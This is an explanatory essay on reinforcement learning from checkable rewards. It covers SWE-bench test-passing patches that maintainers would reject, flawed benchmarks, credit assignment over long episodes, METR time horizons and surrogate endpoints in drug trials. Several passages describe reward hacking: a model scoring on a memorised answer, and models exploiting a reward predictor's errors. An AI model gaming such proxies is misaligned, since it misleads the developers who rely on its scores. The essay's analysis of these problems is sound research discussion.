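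METR's staff estimated that the patches that passed would take an average of 26 minutes each to repair, about a third of the time the original developers had needed for the whole job. These are rough guesses about only four patches, made without the projects' own developers, and both projects have unusually high standards.

The follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), is much stronger. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark that runs tests to score patches for 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. METR hired four active maintainers of three of these projects, the people who decide what goes into them, to review 296 patches by five AI models. Nearly all the patches had passed the tests, and the maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written them.

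The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Some of their decisions therefore reflected taste or chance. METR corrected for this by treating 68% as a perfect score, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%.

Even after this correction, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their patches than when the tests did. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. They rejected some for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the original problem, and the tests should have caught those failures.

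METR cautions that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, and it thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and later ones may do better. But METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made the study more lenient.

A patch has to pass the tests and meet the project's other standards before anyone merges it, so fewer patches will qualify for merging than pass the tests, however evenly a developer trained the model. The gap therefore doesn't prove that training against tests teaches models to neglect everything else. A gap that grows as models improve would be better evidence. METR found that the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but with a standard error of 5.5. When it counted only models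 that were the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. These estimates are too uncertain to show whether the gap is growing.

Some of the details don't fit this pattern. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which the tests don't measure. GPT-5 passed the tests almost as often as Sonnet 4.5 but wrote noticeably worse code. Developers evidently have ways to improve code quality besides tests, and some had used them better than others.

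### When the checker is wrong

A test can also be wrong about the part of the goal it is supposed to measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified were flawed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) later reported on 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. That is 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, even if all the problems OpenAI didn't audit are sound.

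In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description left out. In one case, the original developer had fixed three bugs together and the tests covered all three, but the model received a description of only one.

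METR had maintainers review a few patches that had *failed* the tests, and they would have accepted one for only 1 of 27 problems. This result and OpenAI's can both be right, because a patch can be bad even when its tests are unfair. OpenAI's engineers asked whether the tests could reject a correct solution, while METR asked whether maintainers would merge particular patches that the tests had rejected.

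OpenAI also found that some of the problems and solutions were in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the problem didn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter, and the model got full credit for an answer it remembered from training.

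OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation five months later. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents under human supervision then judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public tasks), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%).

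Besides strict tests and missing instructions, the audit found misleading instructions and tests so thin that an incomplete fix could pass. Human reviewers picked thin tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the AI agents did so in 4.1%. The share of tasks that the best models passed had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 72.6% of the tasks are sound, so a model that passed 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones.

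Both benchmarks are meant to measure models, and OpenAI's audits don't show how such flaws affect training. But developers can turn the same kind of project history into training tasks, and the flaws would then enter the reward. A test that is too strict gives some correct solutions a zero, while one that checks too little rewards incomplete work, a systematic flaw that more data won't average out. Tencent's two extra checks on its verifiers are meant to catch these errors. OpenAI's experience suggests that they are hard to find by reading, since SWE-bench Verified came from a review in which three experts had examined every problem.

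### How verifiable is "verifiable"?

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific research, ranks the ways of checking a result in eight tiers. Formal proof checkers come first, followed by tests that a computer can run and by physical experiments. Human judgment and evaluations by other models are near the bottom. The ranking is based on how far people can trust a check's answer, not on how much of the goal the check covers, and a more trustworthy check can cover less of the goal.

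A proof checker is almost never wrong, but it checks only the formal statement, which can be as incomplete as the weak program specifications mentioned earlier. A maintainer's review covers nearly everything that matters to a software project but is less reliable: maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted. Running a project's tests falls between the two in both reliability and coverage. So even in mathematics and programming, some tasks are more verifiable than others, and a task that counts as verifiable may have a reliable check for only a small part of what people want from it.

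Developers can extend what automatic checkers cover. A program can check formatting and measure how much of a patch the tests cover, so developers could easily add both to the reward. It is much harder to write a program that judges whether documentation is clear, or whether another programmer will find the code easy to change in two years. Developers have good reason to add the easiest checks first, so the remaining requirements will be the hardest to measure. METR thought that the gap between tests and full review was less likely to be a lasting barrier if AI judges could give useful rewards for those requirements.

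## Delayed rewards and longer tasks

Tests can score a patch within minutes of the model finishing it, but other results arrive much later. People who discuss this problem use "long" in three senses. An attempt can take many steps before any reward arrives. A result can take a long time to appear, even after a short attempt. And a task can be long because it would take a person days, even if a program can check the finished work at once.

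| Task | Steps before the reward | Wait for the result | Time a person would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a leaflet to inform voters, with a quiz a year later | 1 | A year | Minutes |
| A program playing Go against itself | About 200 | A minute or two | An hour or more |
| A two-day programming job with a set of tests | Thousands | Minutes | Two days |
| Running a company for a year | Thousands | A year | A year |

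When a task has many steps, it is hard to tell which of them helped, and a long wait for the result limits how often a developer can correct the model. A programming job that would take a person two days involves many steps but hardly any wait, so success at such jobs is poor evidence that AI can learn to inform voters or run companies, where results take much longer to appear.

### Finding the step that mattered

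Researchers call the problem of working out which steps caused a result credit assignment. In the training rule for the campaign's messages, π(y | x) was the probability of a whole message. A model writes its message piece by piece, so that probability is a product of many smaller ones, and its logarithm is a sum:

change in weights ∝ (r − b) × [∇ log π(a₁ | s₁) + ∇ log π(a₂ | s₂) + … + ∇ log π(a_T | s_T)]

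Here a_t is the action at step t, s_t is everything the model had seen by then, and T is the number of steps. Every step gets the same multiplier, r − b, whether it helped, hurt or made no difference. This works on average because a useless step turns up equally often in good and bad attempts, so its contributions eventually cancel, though they add noise until then.

Suppose a model makes a series of random yes-or-no choices, all controlled by the same single weight, and only the first choice affects the reward. Yes earns 1 and no earns 0, so the baseline b is 0.5. The first choice then always contributes +0.25 to the update, which pushes the model towards yes. Each later choice contributes +0.25 or −0.25 at random. With 101 choices, the random part of the update has a standard deviation of 0.25 × √100 = 2.5, ten times the useful part. With 10,001 choices, it is a hundred times the useful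 part. Averaging the updates over 100 episodes reduces the random part to the size of the useful part in the shorter task, but the longer task needs 10,000 episodes.

Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) argue in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* that when the reward correlates only weakly with any single action, as they think it does in every hard task, the variance of the basic estimate grows almost in proportion to T, the number of steps in an episode. The number of episodes needed for a given precision grows at the same rate. Because each episode is also T steps long, the total work grows with T². By this reasoning, a task with ten times as many steps takes a hundred times as much computing if the developer does nothing to reduce it.

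Their solution was to vary the model's weights instead of its individual actions. An evolution strategy changes the weights at random before an episode starts, plays the whole episode with them, and moves towards the changes that scored well. The variance then no longer depends on T. Using 1,440 processor cores, the team took under ten minutes to teach a simulated humanoid to walk. On most of the Atari video games they tried, the method matched an established algorithm but needed three to ten times as much data. Its weakness is that one score gives little information about which of the many weight changes helped.

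### The information in a pass or a fail

A result also limits how much a model can learn from an attempt. Information theory measures this in bits, and one bit is what you learn from a fair coin toss. If a model succeeds with probability p, finding out whether it passed gives at most

I(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. That is 1 bit at a success rate of 50% but only 0.08 bits at 1%, because a failure that was almost certain teaches very little.

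In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares this with pretraining, where the model is scored on every token (word fragment) it predicts. Each token provides at most 16 bits of information early on and perhaps 3 bits for most of the training. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens before its answer is marked right or wrong, which gives it less than 0.0001 bits per token. An agent that works through a million tokens gets at most one bit for all of them. Ord quotes the writer Steve Newman, who calls one bit of learning per month a slow way to train models to manage month-long projects.

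Ord notes that his figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn less in either kind of training. He adds that a developer can provide more than one bit by scoring partial success. Some bits are also more useful than others, because whether a model succeeded at a task always bears on that task, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment hardly matters.

If reinforcement learning supplies so little information, a very small part of a model should be able to store all of it. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* describes a test of this prediction. John Schulman and colleagues froze the weights of an eight-billion-parameter model and trained only a small add-on, a technique known as LoRA. They used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which provide at most about 320,000 bits in total. The smallest add-on had three million adjustable numbers, and it learned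 as well as a model in which every weight could change.

The result fits Ord's arithmetic, but it also shows that a small amount of information can improve a model substantially. R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts gave it at most 5.3 million bits, about two-thirds of a megabyte, which was enough to raise its accuracy on the competition problems fivefold.

An essay from July 2026, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, tries to explain this in response to Ord and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had made a similar calculation. Reinforcement learning often improves a language model noticeably within ten updates, which would be almost impossible in pretraining. The essay proposes that each bit from reinforcement learning concerns success at the task, whereas most of what pretraining provides concerns words that have no effect on success. As evidence, it cites models trained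 to imitate their own successful attempts, which get a signal on every token but still improve less than models trained on the single result.

The essay's explanation is admittedly speculative, and it assumes that the reward specifies the goal perfectly. That is reasonable for a competition problem. But for the model that canvasses Bob, the single bit records only whether he pledged his vote, even if the developer wanted him to understand the election. So the argument that a few bits are enough applies much better to measurable goals than to hard-to-measure ones.

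Both sides also expect the gains to be narrow. Ord suspects that reinforcement learning makes models much better at whatever developers choose to train and little better at anything else, while pretraining taught them thousands of subjects that nobody had in mind. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* describes models improving sharply on the rewarded task and staying about the same, or getting slightly worse, on the rest. If they are right, skill carries over only partly to goals that were not scored, which is what Christiano's argument requires. Neither essay measures how much carries over.

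Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates from OpenAI's benchmark results that a developer needs 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more computation when it answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on scaling reinforcement learning is thin and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast. Ord's estimate also combines everything that limits the training, so it can't show how much of the difficulty comes from long episodes.

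### Do longer episodes need more data in theory?

Theorists have asked whether longer tasks require more data in simpler problems, where a learner moves among a fixed set of situations, called states. By 2018, the best mathematical results showed that the amount of data needed hardly depended on the length of an episode, although practitioners found long tasks very hard. In *Open Problem*, Jiang and Agarwal (2018) suspected that the results missed this difficulty because of technical assumptions, and asked whether anyone could prove without those assumptions that longer episodes require more data.

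They conjectured that a learner needs at least about SAH/ε² episodes, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the horizon, and ε how far the learner's average reward may fall short of the best possible. The conjecture turned out to be false. Another team refuted it in 2020 with a method too slow to use. Zhang, Ji and Du (2020), in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, then gave an efficient algorithm that needs about

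SA/ε² + S²A/ε

episodes, apart from factors that grow only with the logarithm of the horizon and the other quantities. With 100 states, 10 actions and ε = 0.01, this comes to 20 million episodes at any horizon, while the conjecture would have required 10 billion at a horizon of 1,000.

The learner can do this because it keeps coming back to the same 100 states. Whatever it learns about a state at step 5 is still true at step 500, so a longer episode involves more decisions but also provides more information about the task. The proof requires the rules of the task to stay the same throughout the episode. Zhang and colleagues note that if the rules can change from step to step, the amount of data must grow with the horizon. They also assume that rewards are never negative and add up to at most 1 per episode. Their result counts episodes, so it doesn't account for how long each one takes.

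The assumption about states doesn't hold for language models. A model's state is all the text it has seen, so it almost never returns to the same one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of only ten tokens, too many for the formula to give a useful limit. Networks handle this by treating similar texts alike, which the theorem doesn't cover. The theory therefore shows that long episodes don't necessarily make learning slow, but it doesn't show that learning is fast for an agent in a large and changing world.

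Two later papers reach opposite conclusions about learning from final results alone. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that a learner who sees only the total reward does worse than one who sees a reward for each step by at most a factor of a fixed power of H, the number of steps in an episode. In the paper's main bound, the error grows with H to the power 3/2 and shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes. If episodes become ten times as long, keeping the error constant could therefore take up to a thousand times as many episodes. The proof also requires the data to cover every action the improved policy would take in each state.

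Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, studies factory lines as well as chains of reasoning, and finds exponential growth. When a semiconductor wafer fails its final test after a hundred processing steps, each step after the faulty one has blurred the evidence a little. If a fraction η of the difference between a good and a bad step survives each later step, only η⁵⁰ is left after fifty. For η = 0.85 that is 0.03%. In simplified form, the furthest step from the end that a learner can still evaluate is

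H_crit ≈ ln(n × Δ²) / ln(1/η)

where n is the number of results and Δ² is the strength of the original signal. With 10,000 wafers, a signal of 0.2 and η = 0.85, this gives 47 steps. With η = 0.90 it gives 72. Because the number of results appears inside a logarithm, testing a million wafers instead of 10,000 adds only 28 steps to the 47. Running many attempts from the same starting point helps little either. If their results have a correlation of 0.1, a thousand attempts are worth at most ten independent ones.

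Jia and colleagues model the reward as a sum over steps, while Emadi mostly considers work in which a single bad step spoils the result. Emadi also explains that the coverage requirement fails in his setting because the data needed to satisfy it grows exponentially with the horizon.

R1-Zero learned from solutions thousands of tokens long with a reward only for the final answer and its format, so the signal in mathematics evidently fades more slowly than 15% per token. If a result gives almost no evidence about an early step, that step hardly affected the result, and the missing signal matters less. But this holds only for the current policy. A beginner at chess who wins a pawn in the opening will often lose anyway, so the results don't show that winning the pawn was good, even though learning this would help a player who could keep the advantage.

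### What the remedies cost

Developers have several ways to score an individual step before the final result arrives. The oldest is a value function, like the second model in PPO, which predicts the final reward from the situation so far. If the predicted chance of success rises from 0.40 to 0.65 after a step, the step immediately earns +0.25. But a wrong prediction gives the wrong credit, and early predictions are the hardest to get right. Emadi cites experiments in which value functions for language models gave nearly the same prediction for every early step.

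Discounting multiplies a reward by a number slightly below 1 for every step of delay. At 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004 of its full value, so it has to be about 21,000 times larger than a reward ten steps away to count as much. Discounting greatly reduces noise because each action is credited mainly with the rewards that soon follow it. Salimans and colleagues call it critical to the success of learning Atari games, but they warn that it misleads the learner when actions have lasting effects. A developer who discounts this heavily trains the system to prefer quick results, whatever the goal was.

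Return redistribution avoids that distortion. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) train a network to go through finished episodes and predict the total reward at each step. If the prediction jumps from 0.2 to 0.7 at the third step, that step gets a credit of 0.5. They compare this to someone who repairs and sells watches. The repair costs are known immediately and the delivery costs only later, but a repairer who can predict the delivery costs can count them at the time of the repair and decide then whether a brand is worth repairing.

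The researchers prove that dividing up the reward in this way never changes which policy is best, as long as the total stays the same. A poor division therefore slows learning but doesn't change its goal. They also prove that an older way of training value functions can need exponentially more updates as the delay grows, and on artificial tasks RUDDER was exponentially faster. RUDDER helps when a reward comes many steps after the action that earned it, but its network learns from completed episodes, so it doesn't shorten the time people have to wait for an episode to finish.

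Step-by-step rewards, also called process rewards, come from a person or a model that judges each step as it happens. They can work well in mathematics. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared grading models trained on judgments of every step with ones trained only on judgments of whole solutions. Each grader picked the best of 500 solutions to a problem, and the graders trained on steps chose better, whatever the amount of training data. The test covered only picking solutions, though, and using the same scores as a reward gives a model much more opportunity to exploit their errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes process rewards as harder to collect and easier to exploit if badly specified. *VeriGate* (2026) is motivated by the same concern and tries to use step scores in GRPO while keeping the more reliable check on the final answer.

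Adding up step scores can also reward the wrong thing. Emadi points out that if each step in a 100-step chain is right 99% of the time, the chain averages 99 correct steps, but only 37% of such chains have every step right. If the chain is a proof, the other 63% are invalid. Developers can avoid relying on a judge by rewarding milestones that a program can check, as T1's developers did with the requirements of their terminal tasks. But somebody has to know the milestones in advance, and for a hard-to-measure goal, often nobody does. A developer could reward the canvassing model for each clear explanation it gives Bob, but would then have to decide what counts as clear and whether clear explanations are what Bob lacks.

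The remedies so far help when a task has many steps. Two others shorten the calendar wait. One is simulation, which replaces the wait with computing time. It lets a program play more games of Go in a day than a person could in a lifetime, and it let Tencent's office agent practise on artificial computers. The simulator must be accurate about whatever matters for the goal. A simulator of Go can be, because people know the rules exactly. A model that plays an undecided voter can take a quiz after every conversation, but unless it learns and forgets the way the real Bob does, its score doesn't show that he would understand the election better.

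The other way to handle delayed rewards is to train on questions whose answers are already known, such as whether a bill passed by June. The developer gives the model only news from before the answer was known and scores its forecast immediately, often by squared error. If the model gave the bill an 80% chance, the penalty is 0.04 if it passed and 0.64 if it didn't. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on resolved prediction-market questions, and it matched or beat the accuracy of OpenAI's o1, a leading model not long before.

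This cuts the wait for feedback from months to seconds. The developer has to make sure that the model hasn't already read the answer, either in its pretraining text or in an article someone edited later. Historical data is also limited, and ten thousand questions about one election provide far fewer than ten thousand independent lessons. More fundamentally, the records contain only what happened after the actions people took. A model can learn from them to predict how the voters in a district will vote, but it can't easily learn which message would have informed those voters better unless the old campaigns varied their messages at random. A developer could still ask the forecaster which message is likely to work best and train on its answer, which is Christiano's second way of winning Bob's vote. This method can target Bob's understanding only if someone recorded voters' understanding in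 the past.

### Cotra's effective horizon length

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra and one of the best-known forecasts of AI progress, took these difficulties into account. Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing it would take to train an AI system with transformative effects on the economy. One of her main quantities was the effective horizon length, which is how much data a model must process, on average, before it is clear whether a change to the model was an improvement. She measured data in subjective seconds, where one subjective second is the amount of data a person would take in during one second.

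The horizon measure combines noise and delay. Predicting the next word has a horizon of about a second, because the prediction can be checked against the actual word immediately. A change to how a model runs a company might take a subjective year to evaluate. In Cotra's calculation, training compute is proportional to the horizon, so for a model of a given size, a one-hour horizon requires 3,600 times as much compute as a one-second horizon, and a one-month horizon requires about 2.6 million times as much. She considered horizons from one second to a billion seconds, or about 32 years, and her forecast depended heavily on which was right.

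Developers have since avoided much of the extra compute that long horizons require by training in stages. They use almost all the data in pretraining, which has the shortest possible horizon, and then do reinforcement learning with longer episodes on a much smaller scale. Ord puts GPT-4's pretraining at about 10¹³ tokens. Even at 10,000 tokens per attempt, R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts come to about 5 × 10¹⁰ tokens, or about 0.5% of that. The longer horizon therefore multiplied the compute for only the small final stage of training. Cotra herself moved towards shorter horizons in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022).

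Developers still train models for long tasks this way in 2026. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, ordinary internet text contains too few examples of an agent carrying out a task, so developers add a stage called mid-training, which uses data that resembles the work they want. Mid-training makes the model succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to have successes to reward. Tencent also trained its office agent with mid-training first and reinforcement learning second.

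The idea of an effective horizon length still applies to whatever a model cannot learn from text or from shorter tasks. Nobody knows how much that is for running a company. For writing software, it has turned out to be much less than Cotra's longest horizons would suggest.

### What METR's time horizons measure

METR tracks this progress with a model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model fails half the time. It measures task length by how long a skilled person needs to complete the task. The values up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and the later ones come from its running chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026).

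| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (released March 2023) | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 (released August 2025) | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (released February 2026) | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (evaluated March 2026) | at least 16 hours |

In the January figures, the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, and later estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and in June it described its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. Because the trend has passed the range these tasks can measure reliably, the data don't show the length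 of the longest task models can now manage.

This is impressive progress on tasks that would take a person a long time, and some evidence of progress on tasks with many steps. Ord notes that METR let OpenAI's o3 use about 16 million tokens per task, and a model cannot do two days of programming without getting many steps right. But METR's horizon does not measure how long a result takes to arrive. Most of its tasks come from software and related technical work, and a program scores most of them as soon as the model stops, so a task that takes a person 16 hours can be scored in a minute. Even a horizon of a month would not show that a model can learn from results that take a month to appear.

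A system can also finish a long task without anyone knowing whether the result is any good. Ding and colleagues examined 24 systems that carry out scientific research by themselves, some from the first idea to the finished paper. Of these, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run. Among the systems based on language models, they found none whose research loop contained a check that outsiders had validated. The one system with such a check predates language-model agents, and its loop closed with a physical measurement.

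### When results take weeks or months

Developers can train on outcomes that arrive weeks or months later, which would narrow the gap between measurable goals and the rest but not close it. R1-Zero went through 10,400 updates. If the results of each update had taken a week to arrive, its training would have lasted 200 years, and if they had taken a month, 867 years. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* reports that a strong model improves noticeably within ten updates on quickly scored tasks. If the same is true of tasks with slow outcomes, ten monthly updates could produce a noticeable improvement in under a year. Developers could then use slow outcomes to make a few large corrections, but not the thousands of small ones that quick outcomes allow.

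A company with many users can learn more reliably from each round of delayed feedback. Suppose a million people discuss an election with an assistant, and three months later they take a test of how well they understand it. With half a million people on each of two versions, the company can detect a difference of less than a hundredth of a standard deviation, according to the formula for comparing scripts. Noise is then no longer the problem, though the company still gets only four rounds a year. The late test is also better than a pledge or a thank-you on the day, because it measures what people have retained. Patience and a large number of users therefore help a lot when a goal has a decent but slow measure.

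Delayed rewards and longer tasks help much less in other cases. Some harms take years to appear, as thalidomide's did after chemists first made it. A government can't run a million national economies side by side to compare policies. More time also doesn't settle what a good life is for a particular person. Waiting improves a score only if the later measurement is closer to the goal than the early one.

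Late results also describe an old model's behaviour, because the company will usually want to release a newer assistant in the three months before the voters take their test. Today's training methods are bad at learning from data from an older model. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* reports that even moderately outdated attempts can stall or destabilize the training of language models, although older game-playing systems tolerated such attempts without difficulty. Reweighting the attempts corrects for their age in principle, but it brings back a lot of noise.

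The company could keep the assistant unchanged until the results are in, and lose three months of improvements each time. Or it could use the delayed results to train a predictor that estimates such results from early signals, and reward the new assistant on the prediction straight away. But the predictor is then a proxy for the test, and an assistant trained against it for thousands of updates can learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes, much as Egashira and colleagues' models learned to write "python".

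## Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials

A company that rewards an assistant based on a predicted test result is using a fast measure in place of a slow outcome. Medical researchers have done the same for decades and have often measured the slow outcome later as well, so medicine has unusually good records of how well such substitutes work.

A clinical endpoint measures how patients feel, function or survive, for example whether they have a stroke. A biomarker is a measurement of a process in the body, such as blood pressure or the amount of a virus in the blood. Researchers use a biomarker as a surrogate endpoint when they judge a treatment by its effect on the biomarker instead of its effect on the clinical endpoint.

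*Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) reviews how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs based on surrogate endpoints. It calls a surrogate validated if a body of research shows that it reliably predicts a treatment's effect on patients. LDL cholesterol, for example, is a validated surrogate for heart disease. Companies developing drugs for several rare diseases use an unvalidated one, the distance a patient can walk in six minutes.

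### What a surrogate saves

Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 5 points in people whose readings have a standard deviation of 15, and also cuts their five-year risk of a heart attack or stroke from 10% to 9%. The fall in blood pressure is a third of a standard deviation, so the formula for comparing two campaign scripts gives about 141 patients per group, and the trial could finish within weeks. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the formula becomes

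n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the risks without and with the drug, and 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². A trial that counts heart attacks and strokes therefore needs about 13,500 patients per group and five years. The surrogate trial needs about 1% as many people.

The wait can be even longer for cancers that patients survive for many years. Median survival for people newly diagnosed with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, is now seven to ten years. In January 2026 the FDA issued a draft policy for judging new myeloma drugs by whether a test can still find cancer cells in the patient. According to Fierce Biotech's *FDA outlines draft policy on MRD, complete response for accelerated approvals*, the test must be able to detect one cancer cell among 100,000 normal ones, and the FDA suggests it could be done nine or twelve months into the trial.

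### The drugs that steadied the heartbeat

The best-known failure of a surrogate endpoint came in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system, and many survivors have extra beats that start in the main pumping chambers. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts that doctors knew these beats could turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping.

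*Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) describes earlier studies in which heart attack survivors with more extra beats died more often, regardless of how well their hearts pumped. Several drugs could suppress the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect that they would save lives. By the spring of 1989, more than 200,000 Americans were taking encainide or flecainide, two of these drugs, according to the manufacturers' estimates.

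*The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990) reports that company records covering over 3,000 patients had shown no sign of serious harm. Such harm is easy to overlook without a comparison group, because when a heart patient on a rhythm drug dies of a disturbed rhythm, the doctor can blame the disease.

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute started the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) in June 1987 at 27 centres and planned to enrol 4,400 patients. Eligible patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. Each patient first tried encainide, flecainide or moricizine while a portable recorder counted the extra beats. Patients entered the main trial only if one of the drugs had suppressed these beats, and the investigators then randomly assigned them to an active drug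 or a placebo. By the end of March 1989, 1,727 of the 2,309 recruits had qualified for the main trial.

This design favoured the drugs, because everyone in the main trial had already responded well on the surrogate. Yet *Preliminary report* (1989) found that after an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped giving both drugs that April. NEJM Clinician (1991), a digest of research for doctors, reports the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated.

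| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

Most of the extra deaths came from disturbed heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. Fainting, heart failure and other non-fatal problems were equally common in both groups, so the investigators could not have detected the danger from milder side effects. The trial continued with moricizine, but in the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on the drug died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 without it. The investigators stopped that trial early too.

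Extra beats were also a poor guide to which treatments helped. Maloney notes that beta blockers, an older type of heart drug, did extend survival after a heart attack, apparently by some means other than suppressing extra beats. A ranking of heart drugs by how many extra beats they suppressed might well have put encainide above beta blockers.

### Why a correlation between patients isn't enough

Studies before CAST correctly found that patients with more extra heartbeats died more often. These studies compared different patients, but a drug changes the number of extra beats within the same patient. If something else causes both the extra beats and the deaths, reducing the beats may not reduce the deaths.

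Suppose half of 1,000 heart attack survivors have badly scarred hearts. Of the 500 with scars, 400 have frequent extra beats, and 10% will die within a year whether or not they have the beats. Of the 500 without bad scarring, 100 have frequent extra beats, and 2% will die, again regardless of the beats. The group with frequent extra beats has 42 deaths among 500 people (8.4%), and the group without them has 18 among 500 (3.6%). Patients with frequent extra beats are therefore more than twice as likely to die. But a drug that only eliminated the extra beats would prevent none of the 60 deaths, because the scars would remain.

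The correlation of 0.5 between the campaign's questionnaire scores and its expert panel's ratings has the same weakness if it comes from comparing existing scripts. Well-researched scripts may do better on both because they contain more facts. A writer could then raise the questionnaire score without adding any facts, for instance by making voters feel more confident.

### The surrogate paradox

A useless surrogate would have explained a drug that did nothing, but encainide and flecainide killed people. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die without treatment. A drug improves the surrogate and thereby prevents 10 of these deaths, but it also causes 25 deaths by another route, perhaps by disturbing the rhythm of a heart under strain. The total effect is

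−10 + 25 = +15

so 115 people die instead of 100, although the surrogate has improved and really does protect people. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. A trial that measured only the surrogate would lead doctors to expect ten fewer deaths. Even a trial that counted deaths would probably miss the harm with 1,000 patients in each group, since the formula for yes-or-no outcomes requires about 6,700. CAST needed far fewer because its drugs more than doubled the risk.

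The paradox can also arise without a second route, if important differences between patients are lost in the average. A drug might lower blood pressure by 5 points in 900 people at little risk of a stroke and raise it by 10 points in 100 people close to having one. Average blood pressure falls by 3.5 points, but strokes may well increase.

Torcetrapib, a Pfizer drug, seems to be a case of the paradox, although nobody has established exactly how it caused harm. People with more HDL, or "good", cholesterol have fewer heart attacks, and torcetrapib raised HDL by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol between particles in the blood. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reports the ILLUMINATE trial, in which about 15,000 high-risk patients took a statin with either torcetrapib or a placebo. After a year on torcetrapib,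 HDL had risen by 72%, according to NEJM Clinician, and LDL, the validated surrogate, had fallen by about a quarter.

The trial was supposed to follow patients for an average of four and a half years, but Pfizer halted it in December 2006, after a median follow-up of 550 days. According to the medical news service MDedge, 82 patients on torcetrapib and 51 patients not on it had died at the time of the interim analysis.

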